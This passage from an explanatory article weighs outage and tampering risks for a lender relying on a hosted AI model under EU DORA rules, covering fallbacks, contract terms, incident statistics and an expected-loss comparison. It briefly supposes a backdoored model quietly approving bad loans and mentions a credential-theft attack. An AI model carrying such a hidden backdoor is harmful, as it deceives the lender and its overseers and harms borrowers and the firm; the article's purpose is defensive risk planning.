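The fallback can be simple. A 24-hour outage like the Microsoft one that UA.News reports would leave the lender with 1,000 undecided applications. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 people a full working day. Most borrowers can wait a day. For those who can't, the lender could keep a basic scoring formula on its own computers. A second hosted model is more capable, but it may depend on the same cloud company as the first. DORA requires documented and tested exit plans for critical or important functions.

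The contract should count wrong answers as incidents, as well as downtime, and set a deadline for reporting them. It should name the companies that host the model and require notice before the provider changes the weights, their precision or the system prompt. The lender can also ask the provider to verify the maker's signature whenever a server loads the model, or to offer attestation. A small lender may have too little bargaining power to get all these terms from a large provider, but a bank can at least point out that DORA requires some of them.

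### The case for proportion

For many firms, altered weights are a less likely problem than an outage, an ordinary update or a stolen password. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, about 51% involved system failures, 27% external events and 10% cybersecurity, and 18% were payment-related. These categories evidently overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. Roughly 29% of the incidents started with a third party.

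Those figures are good evidence that outages are common, but weaker evidence that tampering is rare. Every affected firm files its own report, so the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 counts many times, while an attack on one bank's model would count once. Most incidents also qualified as major because a service was down for a long time or many clients or transactions were affected. A backdoor that made a bank's model approve five bad loans a month would probably meet neither criterion, even if the bank found it.

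Credential theft, as in the LiteLLM attack, is also better documented than weight tampering. A firm can limit the damage by giving each program its own API key with a spending cap, and by replacing the keys regularly.

A lender could try to compare the risks of outages and tampering by expected loss. Suppose it has two outages a year that cost $5,000 each, and that a tampered model would cost it $500,000. If the yearly chance of tampering is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500, a twentieth of the loss from outages. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss equals the loss from outages. RAND's ratings don't give the probability of tampering needed for this calculation.

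The lender can make most of its decisions without that number. A pinned version, daily tests, logs and a tested fallback would cost it about $5,000 in a year when it had to change versions, not counting the work of protecting the logs. Ordinary faults alone could justify that expense. The second model costs $17,000 a year, which is harder to justify by the risk of tampering alone, but it would also catch some of the first model's ordinary errors on the largest loans. A firm that uses the same hosted model only to draft newsletters could reasonably use just a capped API key and an editor who reads each draft.
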